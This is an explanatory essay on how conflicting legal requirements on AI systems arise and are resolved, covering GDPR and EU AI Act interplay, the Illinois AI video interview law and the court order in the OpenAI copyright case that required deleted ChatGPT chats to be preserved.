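# Conflicting Legal Requirements on AI Systems and How They Are Resolved

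## What does it mean for legal requirements on an AI system to conflict?

A company that builds or uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to obey many laws. A few are specifically about AI, but most are older and more general, such as laws on data protection, employment, evidence or trade secrets. Different legislatures wrote them at different times and for different purposes, and no one is responsible for checking each against all the others. Sometimes one law requires a step that another forbids. Lawyers call this a conflict of norms, where a norm is any rule that directs conduct.

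Legal requirements on an AI system are sometimes said to conflict because a company cannot comply with both. Often the company can comply with both, but doing so is expensive. Companies have a reason to blur this difference, since impossibility is a better excuse for not complying than expense.

### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright set out the basic kinds of rule in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963). An obligation requires an act, a prohibition forbids it, and a permission allows it. Obligations and prohibitions can each be restated as the other, so a ban on training a model on medical records is an obligation to refrain from doing so. Nobody can break a permission, however, so a company that may sell a product but doesn't has done nothing wrong.

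Rules also have conditions of application. Von Wright's example is an order to shut a certain window if it starts raining, which requires nothing of the person who receives it on a dry day. Most rules on AI have this form. They bind a company if it offers a certain type of system, if the system handles data about people, or if one of those people makes a request.

### The main laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, governs the processing of personal data, meaning data that can identify a person. Those who decide why and how to process such data may use only what is necessary for their purpose, and must erase it on request once they no longer need it for that purpose.

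The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to product-safety law. It bans a few practices and places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. The provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, carries most of these duties. The deployer, which uses the system professionally, has fewer, such as following the instructions for use. The AI Act and the GDPR overlap whenever an AI system processes personal data. Winau (2023), in *Areas of Tension in the Application of AI and Data Protection Law*, considers this the normal case, since a small amount of personal data in an otherwise anonymous data set is enough for the GDPR to apply.

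In the United States, Congress and federal agencies make rules for the whole country, and each state makes its own. Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, in effect since January 2020, is an early state law on AI. It applies to employers that ask job applicants to record video interviews and then use AI to analyse the recordings. These employers must tell applicants about the analysis beforehand, explain how the AI works and get their consent.

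### Strict conflict, conditional conflict and tension

Two legal requirements strictly conflict when the regulated party cannot comply with both. For example, a regulator might order a company to hand over a copy of its AI model while a court forbids the company to give a copy to anyone. *A Functional Taxonomy of Normative Conflict* (Hill, 1987) describes a real case from 1840, in which one authority ordered the sheriff of Middlesex to pay the proceeds of a sale to a creditor and another ordered the sheriff not to. Hill notes that such clear examples are rare.

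Two legal requirements can conflict without either authority having made a mistake. Von Wright returned to this point in a later chapter, *Deontic Logic*. One person who orders you both to open a window and to leave it shut is talking nonsense, but if two people each give you one of those orders, both orders can exist, and you face a "conflict of wills". AI companies mostly face the second situation.

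In a conditional conflict, the requirements clash only in certain circumstances. For example, the Illinois statute requires an employer to delete an applicant's interview, including backup copies, within 30 days if the applicant asks. A federal employment rule, *Preservation of records made or kept* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, requires employers to keep hiring records for a year. An employer can follow both rules as long as no applicant asks for deletion, but not if one asks a month after being rejected. The conflict is then as serious as the sheriff's, even though it depends on a request.

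In a tension, which is milder, the parties can meet all the requirements, but doing so compromises the purpose of at least one. Winau's example is a system that selects job applicants. The AI Act requires it to be appropriately accurate, which may take a large amount of good training data, some of it sensitive, while the GDPR's principle of data minimisation calls for as little personal data as the purpose allows. A provider can comply with both, because the GDPR judges what data is "necessary" by the purpose of the processing, so a purpose that needs more data permits more. Winau adds that using less data sometimes improves accuracy. But the provider has no rule for balancing the two requirements. Winau, writing about the European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act, thought it a mistake to let the two laws simply exist side by side.

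Whether two requirements strictly conflict or are only in tension depends on what one holds fixed. Hill discusses a 1939 English case about a Liverpool bus driver who had a duty to drive carefully and a duty to keep to the timetable. In Hill's illustration, the route takes at least an hour and a quarter to drive safely, but the timetable allows an hour and ten minutes. The two duties don't logically contradict each other, but the driver cannot fulfill both unless the bus company changes the timetable. Likewise, a firm with three reviewers cannot have a human read ten thousand complaints a day, though it could hire more reviewers. A claim that compliance is impossible always rests on unstated assumptions about what cannot change, so it helps to identify them.

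### Minimum and maximum periods

Many supposed conflicts concern how long to keep something, and comparing the required periods settles them. Two minimum periods never conflict. If one rule requires a company to keep a record for at least six months and another for at least twelve, keeping it for twelve months satisfies both. The federal hiring rule contains two minimums: one year ordinarily, and until the case is finally over if someone has filed a discrimination charge. An employer facing a charge keeps the relevant records for whichever period is longer. Two maximum periods don't conflict either, because deleting the record by the earlier deadline satisfies both.

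A minimum retention period can conflict with a maximum one. Suppose one rule allows deletion from day *a* onward, and another requires it by the end of day *b*. The employer can comply with both rules exactly when *a* ≤ *b*, by deleting on any day from *a* to *b*.

Suppose an employer rejects an applicant on 1 March 2026, after the interview. The federal year runs to 1 March 2027. If the applicant asks for deletion on 1 April 2026, the Illinois deadline is 1 May 2026, ten months before the federal year ends, so the employer cannot comply with both laws. If the applicant waits until 10 February 2027, the deadline is 12 March, and the employer can delete the video lawfully in the days between the end of the federal year and that deadline. The conflict therefore depends on an early request, or on a pending charge, which moves *a* to an unknown future date. *Companies Using Video Interviewing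 Beware* (Forman, Glasser and Aibel, 2019) warned of this kind of conflict before the governor signed the bill. It pointed to employers' duty to preserve evidence when they reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, which is another minimum with no fixed end.

### Rules that clash only as a set

The deletion example generalises. Each rule allows some of the courses of action open to the regulated party and excludes the rest. The party can obey all the rules if at least one course of action complies with every rule. If none does, the rules are jointly unsatisfiable. In symbols, if *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the sets of courses of action that each rule allows, the rules are jointly unsatisfiable when *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ is empty.

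Von Wright proposed much the same test in 1963, but took into account the conditions under which each command applies. To use it, one lists every situation in which the commands could apply and checks whether a single course of action would satisfy everything they require in that situation. A set of commands is consistent only if it passes in every situation. If it fails in some situations but not all, it is inconsistent under those conditions, which is what "conditional conflict" means here. If it fails in all of them, von Wright calls the inconsistency "absolute".

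The reason for talking about sets at all, and not just pairs, is that rules can be compatible two by two and still impossible together. Imagine a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans, under three rules:

1. Keep a log of every decision.
2. When a person asks, keep no personal data about that person.
3. Leave any log that you keep unaltered.

Each rule is sensible. The first lets an auditor reconstruct what happened, the second protects privacy, and the third stops the bank from tampering with the evidence. Suppose a customer whose name and income are in the log makes a request under rule 2. The bank has three options.

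| What the bank does with the log entry | Rule 1 (keep a log) | Rule 2 (no personal data) | Rule 3 (no alterations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it intact | complies | breach | complies |
| Keeps it with the customer's data cut out | complies | complies | breach |
| Deletes it | breach | complies | complies |

The bank can comply with any two of the rules, but not all three. It can satisfy rules 1 and 2 by cutting the data out of the entry, rules 1 and 3 by keeping the entry as it is, and rules 2 and 3 by deleting the entry, since rule 3 protects only logs that the bank keeps. The three conflict because rule 1 requires a log of the decision, rule 3 requires that log to be the original, and the original contains the data that rule 2 forbids. A lawyer who compared the rules only in pairs would find no conflict, which is one reason to check whole rule sets by software.

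The conflict arises only because the log contains personal data. If the bank had designed a log without any, the customer's request would not have affected it, and the bank could have followed all three rules. This solution is less reliable than it may seem because, as Winau notes, data can become personal data later, when further information lets someone identify the person. For example, a log of bare case numbers is not anonymous if the bank's other files link those numbers to customers.

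The set test also misses one kind of problem. Von Wright describes "Sisyphos-orders", a pair of standing orders to open a window whenever it is closed and to close it whenever it is open. The orders are consistent because a person can obey whichever order applies at any given moment, but obeying one triggers the other without end. A careless drafter could create the same problem in data law with a duty to erase everything about a person on request and a duty to record each erasure under the person's name. Every erasure would then create a new record to erase.

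### Narrow and wide definitions

So far, "conflict" has meant that nobody could comply with all the requirements. Legal theorists call this the impossibility-of-joint-compliance test and have argued for decades about whether it is too narrow.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen changed his mind about whether legal conflicts exist at all. In 1960 he still held that "a conflict of norms is just as meaningless as a logical contradiction". *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts* (Carpentier, 2020) contrasts this line with an article Kelsen published two years later. On his earlier view, competent interpretation removes any apparent conflict in the raw legal material. *Between holism and realism*, a study of Kelsen's two theories, gives the example of a law that punishes theft and a provision that exempts children under fourteen. If the provision is read as an exception to the law, no conflict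 remains. On his later view, both rules remain valid until a further rule removes one of them, which is closer to the position of a company holding two incompatible orders. His later definition is also broader, since it includes conditional conflicts by saying that two norms conflict if obeying or applying one "necessarily or possibly" violates the other.

Most of the disagreement over how broadly to define conflict is about permissions. Suppose one statute permits a practice and another forbids it. A company that avoids the practice obeys both, so on the narrow test there is no conflict. Von Wright's full definition goes further. A mixed set of commands and permissions is consistent only if, for each permission, one can use it while obeying all the commands. Carpentier reaches a similar conclusion by considering the judge instead of the company. If a company did engage in the practice, a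 court cannot justify its decision by both statutes. It has to pick one, even though the company could have obeyed both by avoiding the practice.

Hill gives the broadest definition, under which norms conflict when one interferes with the intended functioning of another. The impossibility of obeying both is just one kind of conflict, which Hill calls contradiction. In a "collision" one rule thwarts another without contradicting it, and in a "competition" the rules of two jurisdictions contend to govern the same case. Even two policies can conflict, such as tax credits for saving energy and a deregulation of natural gas that encourages people to burn more of it. By this definition accuracy and data minimisation conflict outright. Hill is surely right that rules interfere with each other far more often than they contradict each other. But a definition this broad covers both the sheriff of Middlesex,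 who needs someone to lift an order, and a provider with a larger compliance budget, who may only need guidance.

In practice, lawyers tend to favor the narrow definition. A contributor to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog attributes this to a legal presumption against conflict, under which lawyers assume that laws fit together and accept only the hardest cases as exceptions. The law has rules for choosing between conflicting norms, for instance that the later or the more specific one prevails. Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of 'Norm Conflict' in International Law and Legal Theory*, objects that the narrow definition prevents anyone from using these rules to find out whether lawmakers meant a permission to prevail over a prohibition, because it does not count the two as conflicting.

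### Does it count if the company can walk away?

Most duties in AI law bind only those who offer or use a system. A firm that places no hiring tool on the market, for example, owes none of the duties of a provider of hiring tools, even if those duties clash. Withdrawal, which means not offering the system or the feature where the rules clash, therefore usually satisfies every requirement at once. Because the allowed sets then share the option "offer nothing", the narrow test, taken literally, would find almost no strict conflicts in the regulation of AI products.

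Some lawyers accept this, reasoning that nobody forced the company into the market and that a conditional duty is easy to avoid. Hill's analysis lends them some support, although it does not deal with companies leaving markets. Hill writes that collisions are "always avoidable" because at least one of the norms is a permission or a power, which somebody has to use before a collision occurs. In 1819 the US Supreme Court struck down Maryland's tax on the national bank. If Maryland had chosen not to levy the tax, there would have been only a potential collision. A right to sell an AI system is a permission in this sense. However, Hill still classes collisions as conflicts, so a conflict can be real even if a party could have avoided it.

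Lawyers on the other side argue that treating withdrawal as compliance can defeat the purpose of the laws. A legislature that sets conditions for high-risk hiring systems presumably wants some systems to meet them. Winau points out that the Commission's draft of the AI Act aimed, among other things, at the free movement of AI-based goods and services. If the combined rules leave nobody able to offer such a system, they amount to a ban that no legislature voted for. A court that answers "you could have stopped selling" also never decides which rule should give way, a complaint Vranes makes about permissions in another setting. American courts have ruled on the stop-selling argument in cases involving state duties and federal prohibitions.

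The second camp has the stronger policy argument, though the first reads most statutes correctly. Neither view helps a company that withdraws too late. The Illinois employer can stop using AI interviews tomorrow, but it already has the videos, the one-year federal retention period is already running, and applicants can still ask for deletion.

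## How does the law decide which of two conflicting rules gives way?

When it is too late to withdraw, courts have five methods for deciding which law gives way. No statute sets the order in which to use them, but judges tend to start with the one that interferes least with the legislation and try another if it fails.

| Method | Who can use it | What it produces | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
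| Read the rules so that both can be obeyed | Anyone, though only a court's reading is final | Two rules, often both narrower | The wording leaves no room |
| Apply a savings clause or express exception | Anyone | The answer the legislature chose | No clause covers the clash, or two clauses defer to each other |
| Apply a priority rule | Mainly courts | One rule set aside | The laws tie, or two priority rules disagree |
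| Balance the interests | The company first, then regulators and courts | An answer for one case | The rule leaves nothing to weigh |
| Excuse the party | Regulators and courts, after the event | Two intact rules and a lower penalty, or none | The party had a choice |

### Reading the rules together

Because of the presumption against conflict, a judge who can read two laws either as clashing or as compatible chooses the compatible reading.

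European regulators work the same way. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, requires platforms to protect minors, which pushes them towards checking users' ages, but the GDPR limits the data they can collect to do so. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, holds that the two laws rank equally and must be interpreted compatibly. Respondents to a public consultation welcomed this position (EDPB, 2026).

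Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the DSA's duty to protect minors can give a platform the legal basis that the GDPR requires, if the platform can show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. But platforms should avoid age checks that unambiguously identify users, and the duty alone does not justify storing a user's age permanently. This interpretation makes both laws slightly narrower than they first appear, since the DSA duty does not extend to identity checks and the GDPR allows some age checks.

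Two laws are easier to reconcile when one permits what the other forbids. The GDPR allows some profiling with special-category data, its term for the most strongly protected personal data, such as ethnic origin, health or religion. The DSA bans platforms from showing advertisements based on such profiling. The EDPB interprets this ban as applying even when the GDPR would allow the profiling, so a platform can comply with both laws by not showing these advertisements.

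This method works only where the wording allows it. A court cannot read "within 30 days" as "after a year" without rewriting the Illinois statute. The method also works badly if each regulator interprets the rules differently. The EDPB therefore wants authorities to consult each other when they assess conduct against a law that another authority supervises, partly to avoid punishing a company twice for the same act.

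### What Article 2(7) of the AI Act settles

Sometimes the legislature has dealt with the overlap in a savings clause, a provision that leaves another law unaffected. Winau criticised the Commission's draft AI Act for having no such clause on data protection. The Commission addressed the matter only in the draft's explanatory memorandum, although other EU data laws had a clause in their text.

The Act as adopted does have such a clause, Article 2(7). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, reworded it. The new version has applied since the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Its first sentence confirms that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act. Its second sentence says the Act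 "shall not affect" the GDPR, but "without prejudice to" Articles 4a and 59 of the Act, which permit certain uses of personal data, so the clause does not limit those two articles.

Outside those two articles, this means a provider cannot argue that the AI Act, as the newer law, has implicitly repealed part of the GDPR, or that the GDPR applies only where the AI Act mentions it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #18* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that the Act's references to GDPR duties are only for clarification.

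High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, and Fazlioglu points out in *EU AI Act* that logs containing personal data make it harder for people to exercise their GDPR rights, such as access and erasure. Article 2(7) preserves those rights without cancelling the duty to log, but it contains no instructions for designing a log that respects both.

The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, but Article 6 of the GDPR permits processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, and the AI Act's logging duty is a legal obligation. Each law therefore refers the provider back to the other, so following the cross-references does little to settle which rule gives way. The provider can resolve the conflict only by asking how much personal data the log needs, which depends on the meaning of "necessary".

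The Data Governance Act of 2022, an EU law on data sharing, explicitly states that data protection law prevails if the two conflict. The AI Act has no such sentence, although its "shall not affect" wording probably has the same effect in a strict conflict. Even an explicit priority rule would not help with a mere tension, where neither law has to give way.

The AI Act contains several more savings clauses, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the official consolidated text. One preserves EU rules on consumer protection and product safety. Another lets member states keep or pass laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. Because these clauses keep other laws in force, a company has more rules to reconcile than if the AI Act had replaced them.

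### When priority rules disagree

If no clause resolves the conflict, a court can fall back on three old maxims. The higher law prevails over the lower (*lex superior*), the later over the earlier (*lex posterior*), and the more specific over the more general (*lex specialis*). Under each maxim, one rule clearly gives way in the case at hand.

Rank outweighs recency and specificity. A national law that conflicts with a directly applicable EU regulation gives way, even if it is newer or more specific, and any national court can set it aside. In the US, federal law similarly preempts conflicting state law. An EU regulation can give way to the EU treaties, but only the EU's Court of Justice can declare it invalid. A company takes a risk if it ignores a rule because it expects the Court to invalidate it.

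When two laws have equal rank, the maxim favouring the later law can conflict with the maxim favouring the more specific one. In 1934 the US Congress gave Native Americans preference for jobs at the Bureau of Indian Affairs. In 1972 it banned racial discrimination in federal employment. Employees who were not Native American sued, arguing that the 1972 law had ended the preference. Theirs was the later law, but the 1934 law was more specific. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974) the Supreme Court upheld the preference, reasoning that a general statute does not ordinarily override a specific one, regardless of which came first.

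The usual justification is that a legislature writing a broad rule probably wasn't thinking about the narrow exception. Better evidence of the legislature's intention can override this guess. In *Mancari*, the evidence supported the guess, since Congress passed new preferences for Native Americans only months after the 1972 law.

The maxims do very little to settle conflicts between the AI Act and the GDPR as a whole. Both laws are regulations of the European Parliament and the Council, so neither outranks the other. The AI Act is eight years newer, but the later-law maxim applies only when the legislation leaves open how the two laws relate, and Article 2(7) of the AI Act already addresses that.

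The maxim that the more specific law prevails can only work on individual provisions of the AI Act and the GDPR, because neither law as a whole is more specific than the other. One law is more specific than another if every case it covers also falls under the other. Winau observes that the AI Act is broader than the GDPR in one respect, since it also covers systems that process no personal data, and narrower in another, since it concerns only certain methods and purposes of processing. The two laws can therefore conflict where they overlap, but neither falls entirely within the other. An AI lawyer will see the AI Act as the more specific law, while a privacy lawyer will see the GDPR that way.

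### Does any part of the AI Act override the GDPR?

The best candidates are the two articles that Article 2(7) exempts. Article 4a lets providers and deployers process special-category data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. It replaced Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 59 allows personal data collected for other purposes to be used to train certain AI systems. *How the EU AI Act Supplements GDPR*, from the trademark association INTA, describes this re-use as exceptional.

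There is a decent textual argument that these articles displace the GDPR. The Act exempts Article 4a from a clause that protects the GDPR, which would be unnecessary if the article changed nothing in the GDPR. *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on fairness rules in the Act, treats the old Article 10(5) as a legal basis that grants rights to providers and describes this aspect as underappreciated. Before the Act was adopted, Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, asked whether the draft version of Article 59 was a *lex specialis* to the GDPR's rule on using data for a new purpose.

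The argument against displacement starts from the GDPR itself, which bans the processing of special-category data but lists derogations that permit it under stated conditions. One of them, Article 9(2)(g), covers processing for a "substantial public interest" on the basis of EU or national law. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that such a law must be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection and provide suitable safeguards. Van Bekkum knew of no such national law in Europe for bias correction. The AI Act therefore supplies the law that Article 9(2)(g) requires. For convenience, van Bekkum calls the AI Act's provision an exception, but concedes that strictly it implements an exception already in the GDPR.

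The drafting supports this second view. Both the Act's preamble on bias correction, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 70*, and Article 4a say that the Act's conditions apply "in addition to" those of the GDPR. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) accordingly treats a bias correction as compliant only if it meets the AI Act's conditions and the GDPR's other obligations. Article 59 similarly works within the GDPR, because the GDPR's rule on using data for new purposes already allows EU laws to authorise re-use. Article 59 applies in regulatory sandboxes, where an authority supervises the testing of new systems, and Fazlioglu notes that such testing still needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

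The second view is stronger. If Article 4a displaced the GDPR, a provider would only have to meet the conditions of Article 4a. If Article 4a only supplies one part of what the GDPR requires, the provider must also have an ordinary legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, inform the people concerned and respect their rights.

Finding that basis isn't easy. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Special category data and bias monitoring under the new EU AI Act* described it as unclear under the draft Act. Two years later, Matheson's *EDPB-EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal* reported that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had asked lawmakers to clarify how Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR apply and to limit the processing to what is "strictly necessary". The lawmakers restored that wording, but Article 4a still names no basis under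 Article 6. A provider of a high-risk system can point to its legal duty to examine its data for bias. Most others cannot, because Article 4a expressly creates no duty for them, so they will probably have to rely on a balance of interests.

In *A view from Brussels* (June 2026), Roccia expected the Commission and the EDPB to issue joint guidelines on the two laws, covering bias detection among other topics. A first draft could come "soon" and a final version by the end of the year.

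### Balancing and proportionality

Balancing means deciding how much weight each interest deserves in the circumstances. In EU law, it is based on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal rank as the EU treaties and so ranks above the GDPR and the AI Act. The Charter protects private life and personal data, but also equality and the freedom to conduct a business, so almost every conflict over AI involves a Charter right on each side.

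Article 52(1) of the Charter sets the conditions for limiting a right. The limit must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be proportionate, which courts usually test in steps:

1. Does the measure pursue a legitimate aim, such as a public interest or the protection of other people's rights?
2. Can it actually help to achieve that aim?
3. Is it necessary, or would something less intrusive do the job as well?
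4. Is the harm to the right out of proportion to the benefit?

Many measures pass the first two steps and fail the third. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice examined an EU directive that made telecoms companies keep records of who had contacted whom for six months to two years. Fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, and the records could help. The directive did not affect the essence of the right to privacy, since the companies didn't store the content of messages. But the Court declared it invalid because it covered practically everyone, including people with no link to any crime, and set no adequate limits on access to the records.

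In that case a whole law failed the proportionality test, but the test more often decides what one company may do. The GDPR allows companies to process personal data for a "legitimate interest", and the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply this to companies that collect training data from websites. The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The company can strengthen its case by doing less harm, for example by not collecting certain categories of data. Whether the processing is lawful therefore depends partly on the company's conduct, which makes no difference under a priority rule.

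The company weighs the competing interests first, and a regulator or court may later disagree. For trade secrets, however, the Court of Justice held in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment that the authority or court does the weighing from the start, balancing the secret against a person's right to an explanation.

A drawback of this flexibility is that an answer may hold for only one case. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for very large platforms, requires Google's parent company Alphabet to share search data with rival search engines after anonymising users' personal data. In 2026 the Commission drew up detailed measures for doing so. In a letter to the Commission, Talus (2026), who chaired the EDPB, suggested improvements but warned that the measures depended on the particular legal framework and facts and might not be enough to anonymise data in other cases, so even a company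 with a very similar problem could not safely copy them.

Winau complains that rules of this kind can produce a fair balance in each case but leave engineers unsure what to build. To avoid that uncertainty, the British government proposed a legal basis without a balancing test, and Parliament enacted one for certain purposes in 2025. Weighing the interests once, in the statute, brings certainty but risks getting unusual cases wrong. Article 4a partly takes this approach, since the European Parliament and Council decided in advance that correcting bias is a substantial public interest. But a provider still has to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work.

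### Has impossibility ever excused a company?

A Roman maxim holds that nobody is bound to do the impossible, and modern statutes sometimes include this principle. Under the GDPR, a company that obtains personal data from a source other than the people concerned normally has to inform them. According to the EDPB's scraping guidelines, it may not have to tell each person individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This excuse covers practical impossibility, such as having no way to reach millions of strangers, whereas a company caught between two laws could physically comply with either one.

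The closest precedents come from competition law. Italian law had set up a consortium of match manufacturers and divided production among its members. EU law forbids companies to agree to such a division. In *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), the Court of Justice held that Italy's competition authority had to disregard the Italian law but could not penalise the companies for past conduct that the law had required. The authority could penalise them if they continued after its decision became final. If the national law had only encouraged the conduct or made it easier, the authority could also penalise past conduct, taking the legal background into account.

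In 2003 the European Commission fined Deutsche Telekom for leaving rivals too small a margin between what they paid for access to its network and what it charged its own customers. The company argued that the German regulator had approved its charges. The Commission found that the company could still have adjusted some of its prices, so the approval did not excuse it, but reduced the fine by 10%, from €14 million to €12.6 million. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2010.

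So impossibility has excused companies completely only for past conduct and only where the law left them no choice, while companies with some choice have had their penalties reduced. Both cases involved national rules that conflicted with EU law, which ranks higher and could apply instead once the dispute ended. If two EU regulations conflicted, the Italian companies' argument that nobody should be punished for obeying the law would be just as strong, but a court would need another way to decide what the company should do next.

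In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), which concerned a landlord that kept tenants' data too long, the Court of Justice ruled that a regulator can impose a GDPR fine only for an intentional or negligent breach. A company that broke the GDPR because another law forced it to could argue that its breach was neither. If that argument succeeded, the company would avoid the fine, but the regulator could still order it to stop the processing. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on how fines relate to such corrective powers.

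AI companies will often struggle to show that they had no choice, because they could have withheld the product. An Illinois employer has a stronger argument if it recorded its videos before anyone noticed the problem, but the argument weakens with each interview it records afterward.

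## Can a company be made to keep AI data that another law tells it to delete?

In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to keep conversations that users had deleted, even if privacy laws required it to erase them. The order lasted four and a half months, and the dispute over what OpenAI did with the data continues.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. The publishers allege that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its language models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats those articles to people who haven't paid for them. Evidence for the second allegation would be in OpenAI's output logs, which record what users typed and what ChatGPT answered.

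OpenAI (2025) said in a court brief that it normally stores a conversation until the user deletes it or closes the account, and then purges it within 30 days. It also deletes chats that the user marks as temporary. But US law requires a company that expects a lawsuit to preserve evidence, which means suspending such routine deletion.

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all its logs. Ona Wang (2025), the magistrate judge who manages the evidence in the case, writes in *Order* that she refused at first, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the deleted chats, and what legal obstacle there was. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations throughout the country and the world". By May it still hadn't told the court whether it would keep the deleted chats voluntarily.

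On 13 May Wang therefore ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, whether a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The two-page order does not name any of the privacy laws, discuss whether one of them prohibited keeping the chats, or apply the comity test that US courts use when foreign law prohibits what they order.

OpenAI took its objections to Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case. The publishers argued that people who use ChatGPT to read articles without paying are more likely to delete their chats to hide it. OpenAI replied that the publishers had no evidence for this and could look for copied articles in the tens of billions of chats it kept anyway. It also argued that compliance would take months of engineering and break its promises to hundreds of millions of users, some of whom had told ChatGPT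 about their finances or a relative's illness. Stein rejected the objections on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

The brief relied mainly on users' choices and on proportionality. In a public statement on 5 June, OpenAI did address whether the order violated the GDPR. It said it was complying because it had to follow the law, and that it was challenging the order.

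### How the duty ended

In August, the two sides agreed on a way to find out whether deleted chats contain more copied articles than other chats. Under the plan, which Wang approved, OpenAI would sample some of the chats marked for deletion, and the parties would then discuss what the results meant for the order, as MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025) reported.

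The parties settled this point in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's general duty to save deleted chats. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

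The parties didn't say why they treated these countries differently, but the obvious reason is European data protection law. The GDPR applies throughout the European Economic Area, the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU, and Switzerland has a similar law.

Even there, OpenAI still had a smaller duty. It agreed to keep saving the chats of accounts associated with nearly ninety website domains that the publishers had listed, wherever the users were. Most of the domains look like news sites, and some end in .es or .co.uk, so a few of these accounts may well belong to people European law protects.

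### Does the GDPR allow a company to obey such an order?

Suppose a woman in Lyon asked ChatGPT about an illness and then, on 1 June 2025, asked OpenAI to erase the conversation. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased on several grounds, most commonly that the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis remains, or that the company processed the data unlawfully. The first ground probably applies here, since OpenAI stored the chat mainly so that she could return to it.

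OpenAI has one month to act on such a request, or three months if the request is complex or OpenAI has received many. In this case, the longer deadline would be 1 September. The US order was in force until 26 September, and nobody knew in June when it would end. OpenAI therefore couldn't satisfy both laws by delaying the deletion until the order ended.

Article 17(3) contains exceptions, two of which could matter. The first covers data that a company needs to keep to comply with a legal obligation, but only an obligation under EU law or the law of a member state, so a federal court order does not qualify. Article 6(3) sets the same limit on legal obligation as a basis for processing data. Without this limit, any government could release companies from the GDPR by ordering them to violate it. Article 48, on the recognition of foreign judgments, reflects a similar concern.

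The second exception is more promising for OpenAI. A company may refuse to erase data to the extent that it needs the data for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims", and the wording does not limit this to claims in European courts. The GDPR uses the same phrase in its rules on sending data abroad. In its 2018 guidelines on those rules, the EDPB accepted that the phrase can cover gathering evidence for a US civil trial.

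The data must still be necessary for the claim. A chat about an illness, for example, has nothing to do with newspaper articles. The publishers could answer that nobody can tell which chats matter until someone has searched them. That is a fair argument for keeping a sample, but a weak one for keeping every deleted chat in Europe.

OpenAI told the New York court that the deleted chats were useless as evidence. But if that was true, the European exception for data needed for a legal claim did not apply, and OpenAI was breaking European law for as long as it obeyed the order. It had a better defence in Europe if the publishers were right that the chats were useful evidence. So although the two legal systems share no rule for resolving the conflict, the outcome in both depended largely on how much the deleted chats would prove.

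Even where the exception applies, it only removes the duty to erase, so OpenAI would still need a legal basis under Article 6 for storing the chat. Because a US order cannot serve as a legal obligation, the most likely basis is OpenAI's legitimate interest in defending itself and avoiding punishment for contempt of court. That interest must be weighed against the user's interests and rights. Separate storage and strict limits on access would help OpenAI in that weighing, and the order required it to segregate the data.

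The original order probably conflicted strictly with the GDPR for a large share of European chats. The remaining duty is much easier to defend because it covers listed accounts that the publishers have a specific reason to suspect. The parties removed most of the conflict by reducing the amount of data kept, without a court deciding which law prevails.

### Twenty million conversations

Keeping chats is a smaller intrusion than giving them to an opponent, and the parties were already fighting over what OpenAI had to hand over. The News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court, had asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. By their account, OpenAI then refused to hand over the full sample and proposed to run its own search and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers'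 work.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, and in December she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that she found OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, because it was removing identifying details and a protective order restricted use of the logs. Stein upheld the orders in January 2026, writing that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents" (quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

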